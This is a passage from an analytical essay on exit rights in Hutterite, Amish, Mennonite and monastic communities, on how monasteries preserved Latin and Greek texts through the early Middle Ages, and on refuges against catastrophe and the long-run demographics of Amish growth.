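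The leading case on these terms is *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970). The Interlake Colony in Manitoba had expelled some members who accepted the teachings of the Radio Church of God, an American broadcasting church. They asked the courts for a share of the colony's assets, and the Supreme Court of Canada refused. Justice Roland Ritchie, writing for the majority, accepted that the colony was a prosperous farm but called it "merely an arm of the church". Its members were not business partners, so they had no share to withdraw. Justice Louis-Philippe Pigeon dissented, arguing that freedom of religion must include the freedom to change one's religion and that a church could not make rules that took this freedom away.

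The majority's reasoning in *Hofer v. Hofer* later reduced Hutterites' taxes. The Canadian government had taxed individual members on a share of their colonies' profits for 1961 to 1966. In *Wipf*, the Federal Court of Appeal applied *Hofer* and ruled that members had no right to the profits, so their only income was their food, clothing, lodging and other support.

Canadian courts require fair procedure when a colony expels members. In *Lakeside Colony v. Hofer* (1992), the Supreme Court of Canada sided with members whom a Manitoba colony had expelled without proper notice. The colony had invited Daniel Hofer Sr. to put his case to a higher church body, but its lawyers ordered him and two others off the land before that meeting. The ruling gave the expelled members a right to a fair hearing but no right to a share of the colony's property. A member who is properly expelled also loses the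 right to live in the colony, according to a judgment in Alexi's *The colony is entitled to a call for expulsion*.

American judges are more reluctant to intervene. In a 1994 case, a federal court in South Dakota declined to settle a property dispute between a colony and its members because doing so would have meant ruling on Hutterite doctrine (Church Law & Tax, 1995). In a later dispute at the Hutterville colony, a court dismissed members' claims for damages because they had renounced individual property (Religion Clause, *Court Dismisses Suit by Hutterite*, 2013).

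The most conservative Anabaptist groups forbid members to sue, though members have repeatedly done so when the church could not settle a quarrel, according to Legault-Laberge's *La culture juridique des anabaptistes au Canada* (2019). WWRN's *Family feud lifts veil on private world of Hutterite colony* describes the Waldners, a couple whose Alberta colony shunned them for taking an internal dispute to court. They refused to leave the place where they had lived since 1974. For months they ate and worshipped alone, and they put up a mirror outside a window so they could watch people on the path a little longer.

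Paying departing members a full share could ruin a colony. If a colony with 50 adult members had land and machinery worth $20 million, each share would be $400,000, and ten departures would cost it $4 million. Farmland is hard to sell piece by piece. Many kibbutzim have instead paid departing members a modest allowance. A similar payment for each year of work would cover someone's first months outside without forcing the colony to sell its fields.

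### Release from monastic vows

In medieval England the crown would order the arrest of a runaway monk if his abbot asked for it. Today the state does not enforce monastic vows, so a monk can leave at any time, though the Church still considers him bound by them.

Catholic law makes it easy to leave a monastery in the early years. A novice can go at any time, and a monk under temporary vows can go when the vows expire. After perpetual vows, a monk must ask for release and give very serious reasons. The head of the order adds an opinion, and the Vatican decides requests from the large international orders. A monk who is also a priest needs a separate release from celibacy. People who leave cannot claim payment for their past work, although the law requires the order to treat them fairly and with charity.

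Monks and nuns who leave usually lose fewer of their relationships than Amish adults who leave, because their parents, siblings and old friends live outside. Their main difficulty is money. A woman who leaves a convent at 55 may have no savings, no pension and no recent employer. In 2020 Cardinal João Braz de Aviz, then head of the Vatican office for religious orders, said that Pope Francis had opened a house in Rome for former nuns, many of them foreigners, whose orders had left them without support.

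### Is the right to leave enough?

The political philosopher Chandran Kukathas argues in *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (1992) and *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003) that a group has legitimate authority over its members as long as they are free to leave. It need not teach them to think critically or treat them equally, and the state should not try to make it more liberal. Members may lose so much by leaving that the decision is hard, but Kukathas thinks this does not make them unfree to leave. His one condition is that there must be a wider society willing to take in those who leave.

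One argument for this view is that the alternative gives the state a lot of power. If officials may intervene whenever they judge that members cannot really leave, they must decide how much schooling, money and contact with outsiders members need to be able to leave, and they will probably use the majority's way of life as the standard. The Canadian school laws that drove the Old Colony to Mexico also had the stated aim of preparing children for the wider society.

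*Hofer v. Hofer* is a difficult case for Kukathas. The philosopher Will Kymlicka used it against him, arguing that people have little freedom to leave if they must give up everything they have worked for. Kukathas can answer that the Hutterites agreed to these terms as adults, although those who grew up in a colony never had anything else to bargain with.

Susan Moller Okin raised a more general objection in *"Mistresses of Their Own Destiny"* (2002). She pointed out that in many traditional groups girls get less schooling than boys, marry young and learn early that their place is in the home, so those with the most reason to leave are the least able to. Okin added that leaving is a poor remedy even for a woman who manages it, because she may love her family and religion and object only to how they treat her. Okin argued that such a woman should not have to give them up when the men don't.

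Departure rates only partly support Okin's argument. Men left Elkhart-LaGrange about twice as often as women, as she would expect, but in Geauga the rates were almost the same. Where women leave less often, the rates don't show whether leaving is harder for them or fewer of them want to. Amish girls get the same eight years of school as boys, so Okin's argument probably applies better to the Bolivian colonies.

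William Galston takes a middle position in *Liberal Pluralism* (2002). He wants the state to leave most groups alone but asks for four conditions:

- members know that other ways of life exist
- they can judge those alternatives
- nobody has brainwashed them
- they are able to take part in at least one other way of life

The Amish seem to meet most of these conditions. They see their neighbors daily, and ex-members find work. It is more debatable whether eight years of school equip someone to judge other ways of life, which is close to Justice Douglas's worry in his *Yoder* dissent. A remote colony where women speak no Spanish probably fails the first and last conditions.

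Rumspringa gives young Amish people a period of freedom and then requires them to choose explicitly whether to join the church. Mazie (2005), in *Consenting Adults?*, examines whether this gives them a meaningful chance to leave. He argues that liberals who favor toleration greatly underestimate what a meaningful right to leave would require, and that those who put personal autonomy first do not appreciate how far the state would have to intervene to provide one. He concludes that the ability to leave is a deeply flawed test of whether a liberal state should accommodate a group.

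He is probably right about the intervention. To give an Amish sixteen-year-old an equal choice, the state would have to send her to high school and perhaps have her live with another family for a time, which would largely end Amish upbringing. But a test that no group passes completely can still be useful, because it can distinguish a settlement where young people speak English and know their neighbors from a colony where they don't.

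Helping people after they decide to leave would require less interference. *The Right to Reasonable Exit and a Religious Education for Moderate Autonomy* proposes that schools should make children able to leave if membership becomes too painful, but should not try to make them rational choosers of their beliefs. *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths* goes further and argues that policy should focus on adults instead of children, giving adults basic rights to leave and a path into general society. This could mean evening classes, language lessons and help with identity papers. A church could hardly object that such help interferes with how it raises its children, although it might still lose more members.

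### Leaving and speaking up

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to a declining organization by leaving, which he called exit, or by complaining and trying to change it, which he called voice. Exit can help voice, because leaders listen more carefully to a critic who could go elsewhere. It can also weaken voice, because the people who care most about a problem are often the first to leave. Hirschman had noticed that Nigeria's railways did not improve when trucks began to compete with them, because the customers who would have complained loudest had switched.

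Departures can make reform less likely even when nobody changes their mind. If 40 of the 100 members of a congregation want to relax a rule, they need to persuade 11 of the other 60 to win a majority. If 25 of the 40 leave instead, the congregation has 75 members, and the 15 remaining critics need to persuade 23 of the same 60.

Amish rules make it hard for individuals to back their say in church decisions with a threat to leave. Unbaptized young people can leave while losing fairly little, but they have no vote on the Ordnung. Baptized members have a vote, but threatening to leave would risk their family ties. Pressure on leaders therefore comes mostly from factions that might leave together and keep one another's company. Such threats can work, as when the Mennonite bishop Jonas Martin gave way on telephones.

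Women in Hutterite and Old Colony communities have the least freedom to leave and the least influence, since only baptized men vote there. Okin argues that a woman who could realistically leave would also have more influence if she stayed.

### What former members report

Faulkner began her interviews partly because television had given a misleading picture of how people leave. The cast of one program, *Breaking Amish*, moved abruptly to large cities where they knew almost nobody. Most of the people she interviewed had stayed near their home communities, and some had not left their parents' houses. Those who moved farther often went where they already knew someone.

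Work mattered a great deal to the people Faulkner interviewed who had left the Amish. Friendships with non-Amish co-workers had more influence than dealings with customers, because these friends introduced them to other ways of thinking and helped them get by after leaving. Limited schooling and English made life afterward harder. These results are preliminary, and Faulkner recruited volunteers, so people with a story to tell may be overrepresented. She also had no plans to interview people who stayed, so friendships with non-Amish co-workers may be just as common among them.

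For *Becoming an Ex* (1988), Helen Rose Fuchs Ebaugh, a sociologist and former nun, interviewed 185 people who had left a role, including former nuns, ex-convicts, divorced people and former doctors. She found a common sequence of doubt, looking at alternatives, a turning point, and a long adjustment in which the old identity still affected how other people saw them. Leaving a convent was thus usually gradual. A member who cannot look at alternatives, as in a remote colony, would have difficulty getting past doubt.

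Organized help for people who leave is patchy and often religious. MAP Ministry, an evangelical mission founded by a former Amish man, helps them find housing and finish their schooling, and also hopes to convert them. In Bolivia, Mennonite missionaries have run a shelter for abused women and girls from the colonies. Liberal colonies such as Campo Chihuahua also take in young people. Leavers who don't want to join another demanding church have fewer sources of help.

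### Abuse

The ability to leave matters most to people being harmed by other members. Between 2005 and 2009, women and girls in Manitoba Colony in eastern Bolivia, an Old Colony settlement that shares its name with the one in Mexico, kept waking up in pain with no memory of the night. Some colonists blamed demons, and others suspected the women of making it up. In June 2009 residents caught two men breaking into a house, and these men named others. The group had sprayed an animal anesthetic into bedrooms and raped the people inside. In 2011 a Bolivian court sentenced seven men to 25 years in prison and an eighth, who had supplied the drug, to 12. There were at least 130 victims, the youngest three years old.

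Colony leaders handed the men over to the police, but only after four years. Most of the women spoke only Low German, so they could not have gone to the authorities alone. Inside the colony they had no vote and had to take complaints to male ministers. Isolation very probably allowed the rapes to go on for longer, though it did not cause them.

The journalist Sarah McClure, in a 2020 investigation for *Cosmopolitan* and Type Investigations, found 52 official cases of child sexual abuse among the Amish in seven states over about two decades. In some churches, an offender could confess the abuse as a sin and be shunned for a few weeks, after which members had to forgive him and let the matter rest. A victim who then went to the police could seem to be refusing to forgive. In 2004 Mary Byler, who had grown up Amish, reported her brothers to the police in Wisconsin for raping her over many years.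 She was also afraid for her younger sister. Courts convicted three of the brothers.

Nobody knows whether abuse is more common among the Amish than elsewhere. Fifty-two cases in a population of several hundred thousand must be far below the real number, as official figures are for any population. The evidence shows that a duty to forgive, combined with distrust of outside courts, can protect offenders. Exemptions from schooling remove another safeguard, because a teacher from outside the community is often the first adult to notice signs of abuse.

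### Satisfaction and upbringing

Members who speak for themselves often defend the arrangement. Mary, a baptized teenager in Busted Halo's *Almost Amish*, had worn ordinary clothes and gone to parties, and thought it good that young people could explore a little before deciding. One teenager's account proves little, but a survey published by Kirk Miller and colleagues in 2007 offers broader evidence. It covered nearly 300 Amish women in Lancaster County, who reported less stress, fewer symptoms of depression, more support from others and less violence from their partners than other women in central Pennsylvania.

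The women's accounts of their lives may be too positive, because the unhappiest may already have left and those who expect to stay for life have reason to make the best of it. But people in unhappy marriages or dull careers also make the best of their situation, and few would say the state should therefore disregard what they report about their lives.

A blogger at Econlib (2010) argues that Amish women are as free as other American women. Using threats of violence to keep women in would be a terrible crime, in the blogger's view, but an Amish girl who marries an Amish boy knows what she is getting into, and her consent counts despite her upbringing. The argument has some force, because nobody chooses the values they grow up with. A child of secular parents in Boston also absorbs a language, a view of marriage and an idea of success long before she can judge them, and most people in every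 society live roughly as those around them do.

The comparison is weaker for what happens after a person makes such a change. The Bostonian who becomes a Catholic or moves to a farm will probably still eat with her parents at Thanksgiving, but a baptized Amish woman who makes an equally large change may not. The Amish woman will also usually have four fewer years of schooling, which makes it harder to support herself.

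The same blogger asks whether it would matter if 90 percent of people were Amish. On a purely legal view it would not, since every woman would still have the same right to leave. But there would be few employers, landlords or possible husbands outside the church, and Kukathas's condition that the wider society be open would be much harder to meet.

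## Did monasteries preserve learning through the early medieval collapse?

Chief Justice Burger repeated a popular view of the early Middle Ages when he wrote in *Yoder* that isolated religious orders had kept Western values alive. In this view, the Roman world collapsed, hardly anyone could still read, and monks kept copying books until the rest of Europe wanted them again. *Medieval Monasticism as Preserver of Western Civilization* (Paparella, 2008) describes the end of the story, when fourteenth-century readers rediscovered the ancient manuscripts that monasteries had preserved.

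If this is right, the monasteries were a refugium, a place where something survives while it disappears elsewhere, and from which it can spread again. Biologists use the word for the pockets of land where plants and animals survived the ice ages.

Reynolds and Wilson write in *Scribes and Scholars*, a standard history of how Greek and Latin literature reached modern readers, that monasteries played the major part in preserving classical literature in the West, "often in spite of themselves". Contrary to the popular story, monks copied almost no classical works during the worst two centuries. They did most of the copying that saved Latin literature later, after a king had restored order and wanted books.

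### What the West lost

In 500, a reader in Italy could still find works by most Latin authors. Rome had 28 public libraries in the fourth century, and booksellers were still producing luxury copies of Virgil at the end of the fifth. Byzantine armies then destroyed the Ostrogothic kingdom of Italy in a war from 535 to 554. Rome may have had half a million inhabitants around 400 and probably had a few tens of thousands after the war. Towns had paid for the schools where boys learned grammar and rhetoric, and wealthy families had bought the books. As the towns and these families declined, education passed to the church, which mainly needed priests who could read scripture.

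Some works that are now lost survived as late as the sixth century. The African writer Fulgentius quoted passages of Petronius that no longer exist, and Martin, bishop of Braga, plagiarized a work by Seneca that has since vanished.

Nobody can calculate what share of Latin literature is lost, because some works must have disappeared without leaving even a title. Livy's history of Rome gives some idea of the scale, since only 35 of its 142 books survive, each about as long as a long modern chapter. Much of the earliest Latin literature was probably lost before 500, so the early medieval collapse can't account for all the losses.

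*Charting the “Rise of the West”* (Buringh and Van Zanden, 2009) estimates how many manuscripts Western Europe produced in each century. The table gives rounded figures from Vikidia's *European Output of Printed Books ca. 1450–1800*, which reproduces these estimates.

| Century | Manuscripts produced | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| 6th | 14,000 | 140 |
| 7th | 11,000 | 110 |
| 8th | 44,000 | 440 |
| 9th | 202,000 | 2,000 |
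| 10th | 136,000 | 1,400 |
| 11th | 212,000 | 2,100 |
| 12th | 769,000 | 7,700 |

These numbers are shaky. Buringh and Van Zanden estimated them from surviving manuscripts, correcting for gaps in the record, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* calls the result "extremely non-robust" because it depends on so many corrections. Our World in Data's *Manuscript production per century, 6th to 15th century* reports that the two researchers consider the figures low.

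By a rough calculation, the estimate could be far too low. About 7,000 manuscripts and fragments survive from the late eighth and ninth centuries, according to History of Information's *About 7000 Manuscripts and Fragments Survive from the Carolingian Renaissance*. Medieval libraries seem to have lost between 25 and 40 percent of their books per century. At 25 percent, about 4 percent of the books would remain after eleven centuries, so 7,000 survivors would imply around 170,000 originals, which is close to the estimate. At 40 percent, they would imply nearly two million.

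The trend is more reliable than the totals because an error in the loss rate distorts neighboring centuries similarly. In the published figures, output rose about nineteenfold between the seventh and ninth centuries. If the loss rate was 40 percent instead of 25, output still rose about twelvefold.

Buringh and Van Zanden conclude that monasteries mattered most for book production in the early period, and that universities and lay readers took over later. This supports the popular view for books in general, but their count includes Bibles, prayer books and theology, which made up most of what early medieval scribes wrote.

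### From Vivarium to Northumbria

Cassiodorus, a retired senior official of the Ostrogothic kings, is the person most likely to have planned to save learning. Some time after 540 he founded a monastery called Vivarium on his estate in the far south of Italy. He gave it a good library, wrote a program of study for it, and told the monks that a copyist fights the devil with pen and ink.

Reynolds and Wilson warn against exaggerating what Cassiodorus did for the classics. The classical books he certainly owned were mostly textbooks and technical manuals, and he seems to have had no poetry. His monastery apparently did not outlast him. Scholars once believed that its books went to the abbey of Bobbio and reached the Middle Ages that way, but the ones they can trace went mainly to Rome, and none of those is a classical text.

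Benedict had a much larger effect without planning it. His Rule, written for the abbey he founded at Montecassino around 529, sets aside time for reading every day and gives each monk a book to read through in Lent. It does not mention copying, but a house of fifty monks needed at least fifty books. Because books wear out, every abbey that followed the Rule had to keep making or obtaining more. The Rule also left the choice of books fairly open, so when some abbots later became interested in Cicero, they had room to include his works.

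Ireland had never belonged to the Roman Empire, so its monks had to learn Latin as a foreign language, from grammar books. Christians in Italy still saw pagan literature as a rival and a temptation, but the Irish had less to fear from it, since hardly anyone around them could read it. Few classical works seem to have reached Ireland, but Irish monks founded houses on the Continent that later held many. Columbanus founded Luxeuil in Burgundy in 590 and Bobbio in northern Italy in 614.

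In northern England, Benedict Biscop founded the twin abbeys of Wearmouth and Jarrow. He made at least six journeys to Italy and brought back an enormous number of books from one of them. Bede, who apparently never left Northumbria, used this library to become the most learned European of his time. Missionaries then took English books, handwriting and teaching to Germany, where a pupil of the Englishman Boniface founded the abbey of Fulda in 744.

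Viking raids and other disorders devastated the English libraries in the ninth century. Northumbria was able to pass on its learning because its scholars had gone abroad before its own libraries were ruined. In the tenth century, English monks again imported books from the Continent, helped by contacts with the French abbeys of Fleury and Corbie.

### Scraped books

Between about 550 and 750, scribes in continental Europe almost stopped copying the Latin classics. Reynolds and Wilson can list only scraps of classical manuscripts from the sixth century, a fragment of the poet Lucan's work from the seventh, and nothing from the early eighth.

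Monks also destroyed older copies. Parchment was expensive, so they washed the ink off books nobody wanted and wrote new texts on the pages. Most of the surviving palimpsests (manuscripts reused this way) come from Luxeuil and Bobbio. The books that scribes reused there and elsewhere included copies of Virgil, Livy, Sallust and many others.

Cicero's *On the Republic* is a famous example. In the seventh century a scribe at Bobbio wrote Augustine's commentary on the Psalms over a fourth- or fifth-century copy of it. In 1819 Angelo Mai, who ran the Vatican Library, found Cicero's text underneath and recovered a good part of it. The rest is lost, except for quotations and the closing section, which other scribes had copied separately. Even less might have survived if the scribe at Bobbio hadn't reused the parchment, because later monks had a reason to keep a copy of Augustine and probably none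 to keep an old book that nobody read.

The monks also scraped off unwanted Christian works, sometimes to make room for ancient grammarians, whom they needed for teaching Latin, so they were not attacking paganism. But monasteries kept what was useful to them, and their needs changed. For two centuries, they had little use for Roman history and poetry.

### The Carolingian copying campaign

Charlemagne, who ruled the Franks from 768 to 814, needed trained priests and officials to run an empire that stretched from the Elbe to the Ebro. Many of the clergy he inherited knew little Latin. Boniface had once heard a priest baptize someone in the name of "the fatherland and the daughter". In 782 Charlemagne invited Alcuin, the head of the cathedral school at York, to take charge of his palace school, and he later ordered monasteries and cathedrals to open schools.

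Schools needed books, and the court helped supply them. By about 790 Charlemagne's library held a wide range of Latin literature, including rare works, and well-connected abbots could have copies made. A fifth-century manuscript of part of Livy was probably in the palace, since scribes copied it at Tours around 800 and at Corbie some fifty years later. Scribes throughout the empire adopted a clear new handwriting, which made the copies easy for any educated person to read.

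The blog The Wrong Monkey (2017) reports that, of the 134 authors and anonymous texts covered in a handbook Reynolds edited on the transmission of the Latin classics, 68 survive in at least one ninth-century manuscript. Reynolds called the fundamental function of the revival "to gather in what could be found" (quoted in the blog Campus Mawrtius, 2006).

The Carolingians found most of the texts in Italy, particularly, it seems, in Ravenna after Charlemagne's forces captured the city. Reynolds and Wilson think that Ireland, England, Spain and Gaul contributed few texts by comparison. The Irish and English mainly supplied teachers, scribes and enthusiasm. Many of the Italian books were centuries old, and some had probably been kept in non-monastic church collections such as those of Rome and Verona. Parchment can last a thousand years if it stays dry, so a text could survive two centuries without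 being read.

Monasteries and cathedrals also kept the revival going after the empire weakened. Charlemagne's grandsons divided the empire in 843, and Vikings, Saracens and Hungarians sacked many abbeys. According to Buringh and Van Zanden's figures, book production fell by about a third in the tenth century but was still three times as high as in the eighth.

Many works were still at risk. Reynolds and Wilson estimate that around 900, Virgil and Terence existed in enough copies to be safe, while Tacitus and Petronius existed in very few. In the eleventh century, monks at Montecassino copied the later books of Tacitus's *Annals*, his *Histories* and Apuleius's novel *The Golden Ass*, all of which might otherwise be lost.

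### Greek learning

The popular account that monasteries preserved learning is least accurate for Greek. Few people in the early medieval West could read the language, and the main collections of Greek literature were in Constantinople, where Roman schools and imperial patronage had continued in some form. The scholars who studied them were often officials, teachers or bishops, though some were monks. Eustathius, a twelfth-century archbishop of Thessalonica, complained that most monks had no interest in books, and told of an abbot who sold a beautiful volume of a Church Father's writings because his monastery had no use for it.

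Keeping so many texts in one region put them at risk. Michael Choniates, an archbishop of Athens trained in the same scholarly world, owned the *Hecale*, a poem by Callimachus that has since disappeared. Several rare works disappear from the record after Crusaders sacked Constantinople in 1204. Reynolds and Wilson consider the sack a greater disaster for literature than the Turkish conquest of 1453, because by then Italian collectors had taken most of the remaining rarities west.

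Scholars in the Islamic world preserved much of Greek science and philosophy. Between the eighth and tenth centuries, translators in Baghdad, many of them Syriac-speaking Christians, put a large part of Greek medicine, mathematics and philosophy into Arabic. Caliphs and courtiers paid for much of the work. Three of the eight books of Apollonius's *Conics*, the main ancient treatise on the ellipse and the parabola, survive only in Arabic.

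### One manuscript of Livy

Books 41 to 45 of Livy's history survive because of a single manuscript, written in the fifth century. It circulated in the Low Countries before reaching Lorsch, a German abbey founded in 764 that had Charlemagne's special patronage. Nobody copied it there or anywhere else. The scholar Simon Grynaeus found it at Lorsch in 1527, and a printer in Basel published the text four years later. The manuscript is now in Vienna.

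The monks of Lorsch kept the book dry and didn't scrape it for reuse, but its survival also took a great deal of luck. If a library loses 25 percent of its books per century, a single manuscript has about a 6 percent chance of lasting ten centuries (0.75 to the tenth power). Keeping more copies in separate places improves the odds, as the table shows.

| Copies at the start | Chance that at least one survives 200 years | Chance that at least one survives 1,000 years |
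|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 6% |
| 3 | 92% | 16% |
| 10 | over 99% | 44% |
| 40 | over 99% | 90% |

The calculation assumes that nobody makes new copies and that each copy's fate is independent of the others. The second assumption fails when a fire or war destroys every book in a town. The loss rate is also an average from later and mostly calmer centuries, so the real chances of survival between 550 and 750 were presumably worse.

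Even so, two centuries without copying would not have destroyed a text that ten separate libraries owned, though it would often have destroyed one with only one or two copies. Modest copying removes most of the danger, because at the same loss rate the number of copies holds steady if scribes make one new copy per century for every three that survive.

### What a refugium needs

The medieval cases suggest five conditions under which a place can carry something through a collapse and pass it on.

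| Condition | A case where it held | A case where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Many separate sites | English monks restocked their libraries from the Continent after the Viking raids | Rare Greek poems disappeared after the sack of Constantinople |
| A routine reason to copy | Monks needed scripture for daily reading and grammar to teach Latin | Scribes had no use for Roman poetry and history between 550 and 750 |
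| Supplies | Wearmouth and Jarrow could spare the skins of some 500 calves for one great Bible | Scribes at Bobbio scraped old books for their parchment |
| Links to other sites | Benedict Biscop fetched books from Italy | Livy's books 41 to 45 stayed at one abbey, and nobody copied them |
| A later society that wants the contents | Charlemagne's schools needed Latin books | Seventh-century monks saw no value in Cicero |

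Even scholars in a capital city could have trouble getting writing materials. Around 1300 Maximus Planudes, a monk and diplomat in Constantinople, asked a friend in Asia Minor for parchment and was annoyed to receive donkey skins.

Monasteries relied on outside contacts to preserve learning more than the popular picture of isolated monks suggests. Lupus, the ninth-century scholar and abbot of Ferrières, wrote to York, Tours and the pope to borrow books. He even asked for works he already owned so that he could compare copies and correct his text. Monasteries that exchanged books kept better texts and lost fewer of them. But the rivers and roads used to carry books also exposed monasteries to raiders.

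A refugium cannot meet the last condition by itself. Benedictine abbeys could last for centuries, long enough for people to want neglected books again. But if Charlemagne's successors had found no use for Latin, the surviving copies would probably have kept disappearing one by one.

### Refuges against modern catastrophes

Modern proposals for refuges mostly aim to save people, because they are designed for disasters that could kill nearly everyone, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2008) that a small band of survivors could not run an industrial economy and would have to hunt or farm by hand. He therefore suggested stocking a refuge with people who already live by simple farming or hunting, and rotating them so that their skills stay fresh.

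In *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes* (2015), Seth Baum, David Denkenberger and Jacob Haqq-Misra argued that a refuge should be cut off from the Earth's surface as well as from other people, for example underground or underwater. In *How Much Could Refuges Help Us Recover from a Global Catastrophe?* (2015), Nick Beckstead thought a purpose-built refuge would make a difference only in a narrow range of disasters, since in most disasters either enough people would survive without it or the refuge would fail too. Governments already have bunkers and submarines, and some remote peoples have almost no outside contact.

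The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which Norway opened in 2008, is closer to a monastic library. It holds duplicates of more than a million seed samples from gene banks around the world. When civil war cut scientists off from a gene bank near Aleppo, they withdrew some of their duplicates in 2015, grew them in Lebanon and Morocco, and later sent fresh seed back to the vault. This worked because the scientists had other sites, a use for the seeds and access to Svalbard.

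### Would the Amish qualify?

The Amish look like good candidates for Hanson's refuge. They live in so many states that a local disaster could not reach them all, although more than half are in Pennsylvania, Ohio and Indiana. They also keep up old skills as part of ordinary life. An Amish farmer plows with horses because his church requires it now, much as a monk learned Latin because he needed it for daily prayer.

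Supplies are their weakest point. Amish households buy steel, fuel, cloth, salt and canning lids, and many farmers buy new seed each year because they plant hybrid corn, which does not breed true. Many Amish men no longer farm. If the factory closed and the shops were empty, a family with a factory wage and a few acres of pasture would be nearly as hungry as its neighbors, although it would probably know more people with food.

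Medical care is a similar difficulty, since the Amish rely on outside hospitals. Some of their children have inherited disorders that are much rarer elsewhere and need special diets or drugs from birth. A pandemic would reach the Amish quickly, because they work and trade with outsiders every day and many are unvaccinated. Their settlements have had measles outbreaks even though they travel by horse.

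Hungry outsiders would also come to Amish farms. Lancaster County is less than two hours' drive from Philadelphia, and the Amish, as pacifists, would have to share their food, lose it to thieves, or depend on whatever police remained. Medieval abbeys were similarly vulnerable, and raiders often attacked them. But those who wanted silver sometimes left the books behind, whereas starving people would take the seed corn.

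More remote enclaves would do better on some of these points. Mennonites who reject mechanical farm equipment, such as some in Belize, should depend less on fuel. The Mennonite colonies in Bolivia and Paraguay are far from likely targets of a nuclear war, but most of them farm soybeans or cattle for sale and rely on diesel tractors.

The knowledge the Amish could pass on is also limited. Their schools stop at eighth grade and leave out science, so they don't train anyone to make antibiotics or generate electricity. A society trying to recover would have to get that knowledge from libraries and surviving specialists, as Charlemagne got most of his books from Italy. The Amish could teach it to farm without oil. They also breed heavy draft horses, which have become scarce in the rest of the country, and their workshops build new horse-drawn machinery. A mare has at most about one foal a year,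 so breeding enough horses for the continent's other farmers would take decades.

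## Can small communities with fixed values matter for a whole civilization?

The Amish could preserve horse farming through a disaster, but small communities might also influence a civilization that never collapses. They could grow until they make up much of its population, or stay small and show everyone else other ways to live.

### The argument from growth

The political scientist Eric Kaufmann made the best-known case that strict religious groups can matter by growing, in *Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?* (2010). Religious people have more children than secular people, and the strictest believers in each religion usually have the most. Kaufmann argued that strict groups also keep enough of their children in the faith for this difference to build up over generations. Once secular couples have fewer than two children on average, strict believers should make up a growing share of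 the population even without converting anyone.

Most of the groups Kaufmann wrote about have not done what he expected. The share of Americans with no religion has risen since 2010, and the Hispanic birth rate has fallen below about 2.1 children per woman, the level at which a population keeps its size. The sociologist Rodney Stark treated 30 percent growth per decade as a conservative assumption for the Mormons, but their church's own membership figures rose only 18 percent between 2010 and 2020. In France, religious families have had more children than secular ones since the eighteenth century, yet the country became steadily more secular. Of Kaufmann's main examples, only the Old Order Anabaptists and the Haredi Jews have clearly kept both high birth rates and high retention.

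Robin Hanson, the economist who suggested stocking a refuge with simple farmers, bases a much bolder forecast on these exceptions. His argument in *Bow To Our Future Overlords* goes roughly as follows:

1. Birth rates have been falling for about 250 years, and societies that tried to reverse such a fall have consistently failed.
2. World population will therefore soon shrink, and the economy with it. Innovation will fall even faster, partly because the population will be older.
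3. A shared world culture spreads the preference for small families, so a group can keep having large ones only if it is very insular. Whole nations were not insular enough, and their cultures converged.
4. The Amish and a few others are insular enough. If the Amish keep doubling every two decades, they or groups like them will eventually replace everyone else.

Hanson adds that refusing modern technology will put such groups at less of a disadvantage when little new technology is appearing. He expects humanity to die out if no group of this kind succeeds, unless the world first develops full artificial general intelligence or ends aging. Either development would make a population forecast over several centuries nearly useless.

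Demographers broadly agree that the world's population will stop growing this century. In *With a Whimper*, Spears and Geruso (2023) warn that birth rates now normal in much of the world would make the population fall faster and further than people commonly realize. At 1.5 children per woman, for example, each generation would be about a quarter smaller than the one before, and the population would halve about every 70 years.

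### How large could the Amish become?

The answer depends heavily on the doubling time. The table starts from the 421,200 Amish of June 2026 and assumes that growth never slows.

| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | After 100 years | After 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | Elizabethtown College's rule of thumb | 13.5 million | 431 million |
| 22 years | Actual Amish growth, 2017–2026 | 9.8 million | 230 million |
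| 27 years | Five children per woman, 85 percent retention | 5.5 million | 72 million |
| 48 years | Hutterite growth since 2009 (higher estimate) | 1.8 million | 7.6 million |

If the population takes two years longer to double, it is 27 percent smaller after one century and 47 percent smaller after two. In *The Amish Population*, Donnermeyer, Anderson and Cooksey (2013) calculated a doubling time of 21.25 years, which falls between the first two rows of the table.

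The Amish would need just over 14 doublings to match today's world population of about 8.3 billion, which would take 285 years at the fast rate and 314 at the recent one. If the rest of the world's population halved every 70 years, the Amish would outnumber it in about 240 years at the recent rate, only a few generations sooner. The forecast therefore depends mostly on whether the Amish can keep up their present growth for more than two centuries.

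### Inherited family size does not guarantee growth

Hanson's forecast resembles a more general claim about natural selection. Collins and Page (2018) argue in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* that children tend to resemble their parents in family size, so people from large families will make up a larger share of each generation. According to Hanson's summary, their model projects that world fertility will start rising again in about 2060 and reach 2.21 children per woman in 2100, compared with 1.82 without this effect.

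Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, show that the conclusion doesn't follow. Their model counts only women and divides them into a high-fertility and a low-fertility type. In the simplest version, daughters of the low type always stay low, and the population eventually shrinks if

p × F < 1

Here F is the number of daughters a high-type woman has, and p is the probability that a daughter stays high-type. This is the growth formula used earlier for the Amish, with daughters in place of all children.

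The fuller version also lets daughters of low-type women become high-type. In the paper's example, high-type women have 1.2 daughters and low-type women 0.33. A daughter of a high-type mother has an 80 percent chance of being high-type herself, compared with 25 percent for a daughter of a low-type mother. Family size therefore runs strongly in families, and high-type women have more than enough daughters to replace themselves. But a population starting with 1,000 high-type women would grow to about 1,230 in two generations and then decline, eventually by about 1.3 percent per generation, because too many daughters of high-type women become low-type for the high type to keep up its numbers.

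The paper also questions whether the high type's fertility will stay high. Its survey data cover 48 mostly developing countries with nearly 45 percent of the world's people. In 46 of them, women born in the late 1980s had fewer children by age 30 than women born in the early 1950s. In India, the number of children by age 30 fell in all 16 groups of women the paper compares, which are defined by region, religion, education and urban or rural residence. In the United States, completed family size was about 20 percent smaller for women born in the 1970s than for those born in the 1940s, among both religious and nonreligious women.

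Selection might also fail because culture keeps changing. The review *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* describes a model by Kolk and colleagues in which low fertility can last only if new lifestyles that favor small families keep appearing. It seems quite possible that they will, since each generation has found new ways to spend its time and money. Each new lifestyle also tempts members of an enclave to leave.

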